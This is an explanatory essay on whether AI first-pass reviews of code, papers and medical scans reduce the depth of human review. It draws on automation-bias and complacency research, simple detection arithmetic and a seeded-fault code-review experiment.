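# Does AI first-pass review weaken human critique?

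## What is an AI first-pass review, and what might it change?

An AI first-pass review is a set of comments that an AI system makes on a piece of work before a human reviewer judges it. The work can be a change to a computer program, a scientific paper, a manager's report or a medical scan. Organisations use AI first-pass review largely because there is more work to review than people can get through. In a survey reported by Kerner (2026) in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In most of these set-ups, a human still reviews the work afterwards and usually makes the decision.

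AI first-pass review is easiest to see in software. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an AI reviewer called Copilot usually finishes its review in under 30 seconds. People can reply to its comments, resolve them or hide them, as they can with a colleague's. By default, Copilot's review does not count as an approval, but a team can configure it to approve. Copilot now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

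Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one such pull request, which a similar tool had reviewed. The pull request changed a single line in a live service and looked like something a colleague would approve after a glance. The AI marked the change as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step where the service checks who is logging in. The problem was fixed before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic sells the tool and chose the anecdote, but the account is plausible.

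The code around that line might also have a second fault that the AI missed. The colleague who opens the page might find it, as they might have without the AI. Or they might see that the serious problem already has a fix, and approve the change. If enough colleagues do the latter, humans contribute less to review. But the review as a whole has not necessarily got worse, since the AI did catch the broken authentication. Whether humans contribute less and whether reviews get worse are separate questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about the other.

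### Who sees the AI's comments, and when

Sometimes only the author sees the AI's comments, before submitting anything. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe pilots at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, in which the tool read over 4,700 manuscripts and gave its comments to the authors alone. NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, has since offered its authors the same tool and does not show the feedback to its reviewers or chairs. Programmers can do something similar with GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025), which has a setting for reviewing drafts before the author publishes them. The human reviewer then gets a cleaner piece of work and no AI opinion to lean on. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing the obvious problems can make a weak paper look stronger than it is, so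 that referees have to work harder to tell it from a good one.

The worry about weakened critique applies most directly when the human reviewer sees the AI's review at the start, as with the one-line change above. This happens outside code review too. The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference gave its volunteer reviewers an AI pre-review of each submission against six criteria, and a companion tool built and tested the submitted software. Ohta, Harris and Carbon (2026), in *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions*, report that most reviewers who answered a survey found this useful but preferred to check the AI's conclusions against their own. However, Jayaram and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to verify the AI's review has less attention for verifying the paper. A similar arrangement puts an AI review next to the human ones, as the AAAI-26 conference did in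 the pilot that *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes.

AI can also comment on a review after the human has written it. At ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback roughly an hour after submission (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The AI pointed out vague criticisms, misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and its designers deliberately kept it from suggesting new criticisms. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This isn't strictly a first-pass review, because the reviewer judges the paper before seeing the AI's comments, but it is a useful comparison because the criticisms in the original review were made without the AI's help.

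Finally, an AI can sort the work and so decide what gets human attention at all. Even a careful reviewer can't critique work that never reaches them. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes "ship without a human review". Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, note that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review. Individuals also sort informally. In the developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of those who used AI for review used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between whole pull requests.

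### Challenge, scrutiny and confidence

An AI first pass might change how often reviewers challenge the work, how deeply they examine it, and how confident reviewers and authors become that it is sound. A challenge here means an objection, question or request for changes by a human reviewer. Depth means how much of the work the reviewer examines and how serious the faults they find are, not how long the review is.

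Software platforms log every comment, but the number of comments is an unreliable measure of how much people challenge each other's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand changed lines in the public code of 224 AI organisations. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI-written code, and to 46% for the rest. The paper calls this suggestive of reduced attention, which is plausible, but the rate would also fall if programmers or their AI tools were removing more faults before a colleague looked. It would fall, too, if changes had got longer without containing proportionately more to discuss, and 67% of respondents in the survey that Kerner reported said that pull requests had grown. The comparison also separates code by whether an AI helped to write it, not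 by whether an AI reviewed it, so the findings may not carry over to AI-reviewed work.

A rise in the number of comments can also mislead. Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. That figure does not separate the AI's comments from the humans', so human challenges could have risen, stayed level or fallen. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that machine comments inflate the apparent effort of review unless they are counted separately.

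Approval rates are no better. Once the authentication fault is fixed, a colleague who reads everything carefully and finds nothing else will approve without comment, and the log will show the same entry as for a colleague who approves without reading anything.

The most direct way to test the depth of a review is to add known errors, called seeded faults, to the work and see which ones reviewers find. When an AI has reviewed the work first, the useful measure is the residual detection rate, which is the share of the faults missed by the AI that the human then finds. Asking people whether they reviewed something is much less informative. In the survey Kerner reported, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code "but not every detail", and 11% said they mostly check that it runs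 and passes its tests.

One can ask authors how confident they are, but their answers are hard to interpret on their own. An author who feels surer after an AI review may be right to, if the review removed faults, so a rise in confidence means little until someone checks it against the quality of the work.

None of these measures covers everything review is for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that colleagues also read each other's code to learn how it works and to train newcomers. A team could catch more faults while fewer of its members understand the program.

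### Complacency, bias, over-reliance and anchoring

Researchers use several terms for the ways a machine's opinion can displace a person's, and they do not always distinguish between them.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system, or what it has checked, less than the risk warrants because the system usually works. Suppose a programmer has read forty AI reviews this month and never found anything to add. On the forty-first, with three other requests waiting, she reads only the AI's summary and approves the code. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes doctors as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, also links complacency to competition for the operator's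 attention.

*Automation bias* means following a system's output instead of doing one's own search. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. Missing alarms seem the harder problem for reviewers. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, which helps guard against false alarms but doesn't help them find faults the AI missed.

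*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI output when the person could have known better. For example, a referee over-relies on an AI if it claims that a study had no control group and the referee repeats this, although page four describes one. If the AI misstates an obscure theorem and a referee from another field believes it, the referee has made a mistake but is hardly to blame, so this isn't over-reliance.

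*Anchoring* is the pull that a first opinion or number exerts on later judgements. For example, a referee who would have given a paper four out of ten might give it five after seeing an AI suggest seven. This can happen even if the referee reads the paper carefully and doesn't think the AI is right. Anchoring is one reason it matters whether the referee reads the paper or the AI's review first. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They thought that readers would be less likely to be biased by the software's output if they first looked at the films without it, but doubted that readers would keep to that order in practice.

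### When does the whole review get worse?

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose the AI finds a share *a* of the faults in a piece of work, and the human then finds a share *r* of those that remain. The AI leaves 1 − *a*, of which the human finds (1 − *a*)*r*, so together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Take an invented case with 100 faults and a human who, unaided, finds 50.

| AI finds (*a*) | Human finds, of the rest (*r*) | Faults the human adds | Total found |
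|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 20 | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 4 | 64% |
| 30% | 50% | 35 | 65% |
| 30% | 10% | 7 | 37% |

If an AI finds 60 of 100 faults and the human reviews the rest as carefully as before, the human reports 20 faults instead of the 50 they would find alone. A large drop in comments therefore doesn't by itself show that the human has become less careful. If the human then finds only 10% of the faults the AI missed, they add just four, but the total is still 64%, well above the 50% they would find alone. If the same inattentive human works with an AI that finds only 30%, the total falls to 37%, and the organisation would have done better without the AI.

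The break-even point follows directly. Write *h* for the share that the unaided human finds, set *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* equal to *h*, and solve:

*r* = (*h* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

For *h* = 50% and *a* = 30%, the formula gives 0.2/0.7, so the human's detection rate on the remaining faults can fall from 50% to about 29% before the review as a whole gets worse. For *a* = 60% the formula gives a negative number, which means the total can't fall below what the human found alone, however inattentive the human becomes.

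A great deal therefore depends on *a*, which is unknown outside a test because nobody has the full list of faults. On 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, Jayaram and colleagues found that their tool caught 89.7%, compared with 55.2% for a single call to a language model. Those errors were serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and the rate for ordinary faults could be quite different.

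The formula also rests on two unsafe assumptions. One is that people accept every true finding the AI makes. If they accept only a share *s*, the total becomes *as* + (1 − *a*)*r*. With *a* = 60%, *r* = 10% and *s* = 70%, the total is 46%, which is less than people would find without the AI, a result the original formula ruled out. Strigini and colleagues allow for this in their model of X-ray reading, which uses separate probabilities for the reader missing a cancer that the machine has marked and missing one that it has not. If the first probability is zero, their equation reduces to the original formula. In their illustrative numbers, readers miss 14% of the easy cancers and 40% of the difficult ones even when the machine has marked them correctly.

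The other assumption is that the faults the AI misses are of average difficulty. Suppose the AI's 60 faults include 45 of the 50 that the human would have found anyway. An undistracted human then finds five of the 40 left over, so *r* is 12.5%, and it would be wrong to call that complacency. Distinguishing complacency from harder faults requires other reviewers who look at the same leftover faults without the AI. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, faced this problem when readers with a computer aid did surprisingly badly on a set of X-rays with many cancers that the aid had missed. They had to recruit a second group, without the aid, to find out whether the cases were just hard.

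An AI helps by catching faults that people would otherwise overlook, so overlap of this kind also affects which AI is worth having. In the worked example from Strigini and colleagues, designers can cut the machine's misses tenfold on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Doing it for the easy cancers, nine-tenths of the cases, lowers the share of cancers that the reader misses from 18.9% to 18.7%. Doing it for the difficult tenth lowers it to 17.1%.

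A change in *a* may also change *r*. If a better AI makes its users less careful, the total can fall. For example, if *a* rises from 30% to 50% while *r* falls from 50% to 20%, the total drops from 65% to 60%. Strigini and colleagues suggested that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as they came to see the machine as more dependable. They thought the effect might be small in breast screening, where cancers are so rare that a reader would hardly notice the machine getting better at finding them. A programmer who reads AI comments on several pull requests a day has many more chances to form an opinion of the tool, right or wrong.

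## Why might people check less after a machine has checked?

Psychologists began studying this question long before AI code reviewers existed, mostly with flight simulators and inspection tasks. They have proposed several explanations, which predict different things about a person who reviews work after an AI.

Even a fully careful reviewer has less to object to after an AI review, so the drop in total objections that most of the explanations predict is weak evidence that people are checking less. A fall in the residual detection rate, the share of faults missed by the AI that the reviewer catches, is better evidence. Timing can also help distinguish between the explanations. If people check less because they have learned to expect good work from the machine, a new user should show no decline, whereas if the cause is being shown a list of faults, the decline should appear from the first review.

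### Attention moves to other work

In a classic experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than people with the changeable one.

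The experimenters also tried the monitoring task on its own, without the steering and the fuel. People then caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. If constant reliability simply made people trusting or drowsy, they should have missed failures here as well. Instead, it seems to let people move their attention to other tasks when those tasks need it. If so, a programmer with one AI-reviewed pull request and a free afternoon might read it as closely as ever, but might read it less closely under a deadline. The residual detection rate should fall as workload and experience with the tool increase. That experience might not need to be long, although 20 minutes in a simulator is a poor guide to how code reviewers might get used to an AI's comments over months.

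Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from how people allocate attention. According to their review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. If this carries over to AI first-pass review, experience alone won't protect senior engineers or referees from complacency.

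The effect of workload has held up better than the effect of reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They noticed fewer failures when they were busier, but reliability made little difference, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally across the displays. Unlike in the 1993 experiment, everyone saw good and bad automation side by side, which may have kept them on guard. Still, the result counts against the idea that people always watch a system less closely the better it is. The participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is a concern for human review after an AI, because a large part of the job is finding what the AI missed.

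### The machine's answer replaces the search

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA on cockpit automation, divided automation bias into errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where someone follows the aid's bad advice.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested whether errors of omission come from having an automated aid or from ordinary inattention. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events over eight trials. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. Both groups faced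 the same events, so general carelessness does not easily explain the difference.

But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. The aid's correct prompts helped them on more events than its failures to prompt hurt them. The students were less vigilant with the aid even though their overall performance improved, and someone who looked only at the six events where it gave no prompt would have concluded that the aid was a bad idea.

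The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, yet on average the students followed 3.92 of the six. A referee who repeats an AI's mistaken criticism makes the same kind of error. This mechanism would therefore lead referees to raise fewer objections that aren't on the AI's list but possibly more unfounded ones that are, and the total number of objections could go up. The results combine all eight trials, so they can't show whether the errors began at once or developed as the students got used to the aid.

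Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did instructing students to verify everything the aid recommended or displaying the word "Verify" next to each recommendation. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which looks slightly too strong given this result. Training may help people question a machine's recommendations, but it seems to help much less with problems the machine doesn't flag, perhaps because nothing on the screen reminds people to apply the lesson.

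Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is another reason to be wary of asking reviewers what they checked.

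### Someone else has already looked

People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others, especially if nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists call this social loafing. It could easily affect a second reviewer, whose effort is hard to see in the final result and may seem redundant if the first reviewer is good.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put in less effort when a machine has already checked. They asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered. One group received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects, and was told to find any it had missed and remove wrong marks. The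 other group saw the same boards without marks and believed that the robot was inspecting different ones. The robot actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had decided in advance where its marks would go.

Each of the four blocks had 80 images and 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five (about 85%), while students working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

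The two groups spent about the same time looking at the boards. Both started at roughly 19 seconds per image and sped up to about 11, and on average they uncovered around nine-tenths of each board. The statistical comparison of effort left out the last block, but search times there were similar too. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They point to an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, in which people called up the information that would have exposed an error, failed to notice the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been. If the same thing happens in code review, a reviewer could scroll through every file and spend a reasonable amount of time on it without examining the code carefully.

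The experiment can't show whether the students' detection declined gradually or was low from the start, because the robot made no misses until the last block and so left them nothing to catch earlier. The evidence for the difference itself is also modest. The reported *p*-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07.

It isn't clear that shared responsibility was the cause either. Both groups said afterwards that they had felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them. The group with the robot also saw red marks on the boards and had watched the robot get everything right for three blocks, and either of these could have affected how they searched. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which gives the responsibility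 explanation some indirect support. But this is a correlation among 39 people, and making errors may simply go along with relying on the aid.

As in the flying task, the whole inspection probably improved. If the students left the robot's 91 correct marks in place and added 3.3 of their own, the group ended up with about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%. Students working alone found about 80%. The students' lapses led to few missed defects because the robot had already found so many, but it did so only because the researchers had set it up that way.

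Other attempts to find loafing have had mixed results. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a robot. People tended to say they tried less hard with the robot, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. When both inspectors are human, the quality of the first seems to matter. In one experiment, people checking after an almost perfect colleague checked less often as time went on. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier researchers found no loafing behind a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people work harder. Shared responsibility should therefore lead reviewers to raise fewer objections beyond the AI's list mainly when they have seen that the AI is good and nobody can trace a missed fault back to them. A reviewer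 who thinks the AI is poor might search more carefully than one working without an AI.

### A list of faults suggests where to stop

Suppose a referee opens a paper and finds an AI review with five criticisms, all about the statistics. The referee reads the statistics closely, agrees with four of the criticisms and feels that the paper has been checked thoroughly. The referee never asks whether the experiment could have answered the paper's question, but might have started with that question if there had been no AI review.

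The list can anchor the referee by drawing attention to certain parts of the work and certain kinds of fault, and it can also make the job look finished. Both effects can occur even if the referee doesn't trust the AI or has never used it before, and a list from a colleague could have the same effects. Referees should therefore raise fewer objections outside the list from the first review, and a larger share of those should be close to the items on it. The drop should be smaller if the referee reads the work before opening the list. If the drop depends heavily on experience with the AI, anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

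The flight and inspection experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because their participants had the machine's output and were also learning how good it was, but they do put some limits on it. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot spent as long as the others and uncovered about as much of each board, so they didn't miss defects because they stopped searching early. Referees have more room to stop too soon, because they can always check another reference or rerun another analysis, whereas a student can uncover a whole circuit board in 11 seconds.

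An experimenter could separate anchoring from trust by giving two groups of new users equally good AI lists of faults, one concentrated on a single part of the work and the other spread across it. If reviewers with the concentrated list missed more faults elsewhere, trust in the AI couldn't easily explain the difference.

### Checking less can be the right decision

Checking less can also be a reasonable choice, though the explanations so far have treated it as a lapse. If an AI has already removed most of the faults, a careful reading is worth less than before, and the reviewer could spend the time on other work.

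Let *p* be the chance that the work still contains a serious fault, *d* the chance that a careful reading finds it, *L* the cost of letting it through and *c* the cost of the reading. The reading is worth doing when

*pdL* > *c*.

In an invented example, one program change in ten has a serious fault. A careful reading takes half an hour and finds half of these faults, and each fault that gets through takes 20 hours to repair. Without an AI, each reading saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 hour, which is twice the time it takes. If an AI catches 60% of the faults and the author fixes them, the chance of a remaining fault drops to 4%. The reading then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. The reviewer would do better to skim this change and spend the time on something riskier.

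Whether a reviewer should still read the code after the AI has reviewed it depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed fault wastes 100 hours instead of 20, the reading still saves two hours on average, and the reviewer should keep doing it. It also depends on which faults are left. If the AI has caught the easy ones and a careful reading finds only an eighth of the rest, the average saving falls to half an hour, which is as long as the reading takes. A second ordinary reading may then be a poor use of time even for important code, and a different kind of check, such as a test or a specialist's review, may be better.

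Reading less after a machine has checked may be reasonable for the reviewer but not for the organisation, because the reviewer spends the half hour checking, while someone else may have to fix any error that gets through. The review can therefore get worse even when the reviewer is responding sensibly to the incentives.

Two programmers might each approve an AI-reviewed change after two minutes, one because she knows the AI rarely misses anything in changes of this type and she has a security patch to read next, the other because he has stopped paying attention. The log would show the same two minutes for both, and both would miss the same fault. Even a serious miss wouldn't show which of them was complacent, because a sensible policy of light checking will let some faults through. Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants, so diagnosing it requires an estimate of how much checking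 was warranted, which observed behaviour doesn't provide.

Changing the conditions is a better way to test whether people are saving effort deliberately than just watching them. If they are, they should go back to careful reading when the stakes rise or the AI gets worse, and they should use the saved effort for something else. In the 1993 experiment, whether the machine's reliability stayed constant made no difference when people had only one task. That fits deliberate effort-saving, since they had nothing to save their attention for, but it fits the attention account equally well.

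Other results are harder to explain as a deliberate saving of effort. Skitka's students guessed that their aid announced only about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. That belief gave them good reason to watch the gauges, yet they missed about 40% of the events that the aid didn't announce. There was no clear sign that they were using the attention elsewhere, because their joystick tracking was no better than that of students without the aid. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot saved no time compared with those who worked alone, yet they found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed. One could reply that very little effort was warranted anyway, because these students were working for course credit and a missed gauge had no consequences for them. Recruiters in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tried less hard when they had a better AI, which both accounts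 would predict.

Evidence also suggests that people are not very good at combining their own judgement with a machine's. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on automated decision aids, people did better with an aid but fell well short of what a statistically ideal user could have achieved with it. They came closer to the ideal when the aid was less reliable. The larger gap with more reliable aids could mean that people relied on them too much or too little. Either way, it is risky to assume that reviewers who check less have worked out how much checking is needed.

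### Is complacency a distinct state?

Some researchers think that the word "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argue that no result could count against it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather describe what people do than infer an uncertain state of mind. Dekker later argued in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that Parasuraman and Manzey's model is circular, because it attributes a missed failure to complacency and then treats the missed failure as evidence of complacency.

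The charge is fair against an accident report that offers the word as its whole explanation. It is less convincing against the 1993 experiment, where the researchers varied the automation and measured how many failures people caught. The difference in failures caught exists whatever one calls it, but the experiment can't establish by itself that people were checking less than they should have.

In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all constantly, and even a sensible schedule of checks will miss something that happens between checks.

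*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard by calculating how often an ideal operator would look at each part of a flight simulation. It then compares this with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the ideal, but they got closer to it over time, whereas growing complacency should have moved them further away. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which is also a problem for the effort-saving account. That result may be peculiar to the simulation, and a code reviewer faces different choices, but it shows that a more reliable machine doesn't automatically justify less checking.

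A special state of mind may not be needed to explain the main findings. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model made of simple connected units that learn from experience. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring under automation and the effect of varying the automation's reliability. It also reproduces the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator, which suggests that the decline is at least partly reversible and a poor basis for judging someone's character.

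## What do code reviewers do when they start from an AI review?

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They asked 29 developers to review small programs with seeded faults. Nearly all the developers were working professionals, and they had 11 years' programming experience on average.

The study used six programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each with a Java and a Python version of between 75 and 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 faults across the 12 versions. About seven in ten made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it or contradicting its documentation, and the rest were bugs. One bug made the hexadecimal setting in a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16. The researchers left out faults that would crash the program because an author would probably notice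 them before asking for a review.

The developers did some reviews without AI help, some starting from a review that GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-line prompt, and some starting from a complete review that listed every seeded fault. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves and had ChatGPT reword them, but told the developers that they were generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete any comment and add their own. Each developer did up to three reviews. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition, with the same mix of programs in each condition.

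| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the AI review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| AI issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
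| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers who started from GPT-4's review reported the most issues, about four more than those without AI help, and their reviews averaged 28 sentences instead of 16. But they didn't find any more of the seeded faults.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 (the author needn't fix it) to 3 (it should block approval). The seeded faults averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided reviewers had found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 probably means little, but the seeded faults were clearly more serious. GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal bug. It called one method's logic sound and suggested that the method might benefit from more comments.

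### How much did the reviewers add themselves?

Tufano and colleagues don't separate the reviewers' own issues from the AI's, but the split can be calculated from their averages. With GPT-4's review, developers reported 11.8 issues, of which 7.1 came from the AI, so they added about 4.7. With the complete review, they reported 9.6, of which 4.0 came from the review, so they added 5.6. Without AI help, they reported 7.7. Developers therefore contributed 39% fewer issues of their own with GPT-4's review and 27% fewer with the complete one.

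Some of that drop comes from overlap with the AI's list and not from less careful searching. The complete review listed only the seeded faults, which allows a rough estimate of the overlap's effect. The programs had four seeded faults on average and unaided reviewers found about half, so about two of their 7.7 issues were seeded faults and 5.7 were other issues. Developers with the complete review added 5.6 other issues. On these figures, the whole fall from 7.7 to 5.6 is because the AI had already listed the seeded faults, and there is no sign that developers searched less carefully for other problems.

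GPT-4's review doesn't allow the same estimate, because nobody knows how many of its comments the reviewers would have made without it. The residual detection rate is more useful here. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded faults on average, and the final reviews contained a median of 50%. So the developers added about 8 percentage points out of the 58 that GPT-4 had left:

(50 − 42)/(100 − 42) ≈ 14%.

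Unaided developers found 50% of the faults. If those given GPT-4's review had found half of the faults it missed, their final reviews would have contained 71%. Instead, human detection fell just enough to cancel the AI's contribution, which is the break-even point in the detection formula.

That 14% is also calculated from the published averages rather than reported by Tufano and colleagues, and it could be well off. The calculation subtracts a mean from a median, which can mislead with only 24 reviews. It also assumes that developers kept every seeded fault GPT-4 had found, but they dropped about a fifth of its comments overall. If they dropped the seeded faults as often as the rest, only 34 percentage points of the final reviews' detection rate came from GPT-4 and 16 came from the developers, who found about 28% of the faults it had missed.

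Chance could also matter a lot. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of finding a seeded fault were almost the same with and without GPT-4's review, but the margin of error runs from half the odds to twice the odds. If the true share of seeded faults found in the final reviews were 60%, for example, the residual detection rate would be 31%, even if reviewers kept every GPT-4 finding.

The faults GPT-4 missed may also have been harder to find than average. The paper doesn't report how often unaided developers found them, though someone could work this out from the public data. Developers who started from the AI review probably found fewer of these faults than they would have found alone, but without that figure it is hard to say how many fewer.

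GPT-4's review seems to have reduced what people found elsewhere, while the complete review did not. This difference is a little odd and may just be noise. But GPT-4's lists were more than twice as long and mostly about minor matters, and a reviewer who has worked through nine comments on naming and documentation may have less patience left for finding a wrong number base. If that explanation is right, an AI that made fewer and more serious comments would harm the human search less.

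### Did they look at less of the code?

The developers without AI help commented on 484 distinct lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's review and 407 for those who had the complete review. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers mostly focused on the places the AI had pointed out. They recommend using automated reviews only as a further check after manual review.

The line counts are weaker evidence for this than they look, because everyone who reviewed a given program in the same condition received the same list. If two developers keep the same seven comments, those comments fall on the same lines, which lowers the total number of distinct lines with comments, however widely each developer searched for other problems. Individual reviews did not clearly differ between conditions in how much code they covered. Reviewers may also have read lines they didn't comment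 on and thought they were fine.

The loss of variety could still be a problem for teams that ask two people to review each change. A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first missed, and will add less if both start from the same list.

The developers did not save any time. Reviews with AI help took about 15 minutes longer on average, but the times varied so much that the difference isn't statistically significant. The researchers also discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Developers who were given the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started without one. Neither the developers nor the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have stopped early.

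Checking what an AI has written also takes time in real work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which an AI proposed fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown went away when Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to click to see them. The reviewers had already made their own comments before the AI proposed fixes, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI affected what they found.

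Developers who started from the complete review submitted reviews containing every seeded fault, yet they were hardly more confident than those who had found half of the faults alone. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding the program, which a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer to do. This finding may not hold for current tools, because developers now use AI to understand code too. Among those in the *Level Up!* survey who used AI for review, 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review.

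### What if the AI found nearly everything?

The complete review simulated a future AI reviewer that finds every important fault. Developers kept essentially all of its comments, but they still spent as long on the review and added more than five issues of their own. So a complete review didn't lead developers to approve the code without looking the first time they used one.

But the experiment can't show how well people check the work of a nearly perfect AI. The complete review left no seeded faults for reviewers to find, so we can't measure how often they would catch ones it missed. It also contained no deliberately wrong comments, so accepting all of them was correct and isn't evidence of over-reliance.

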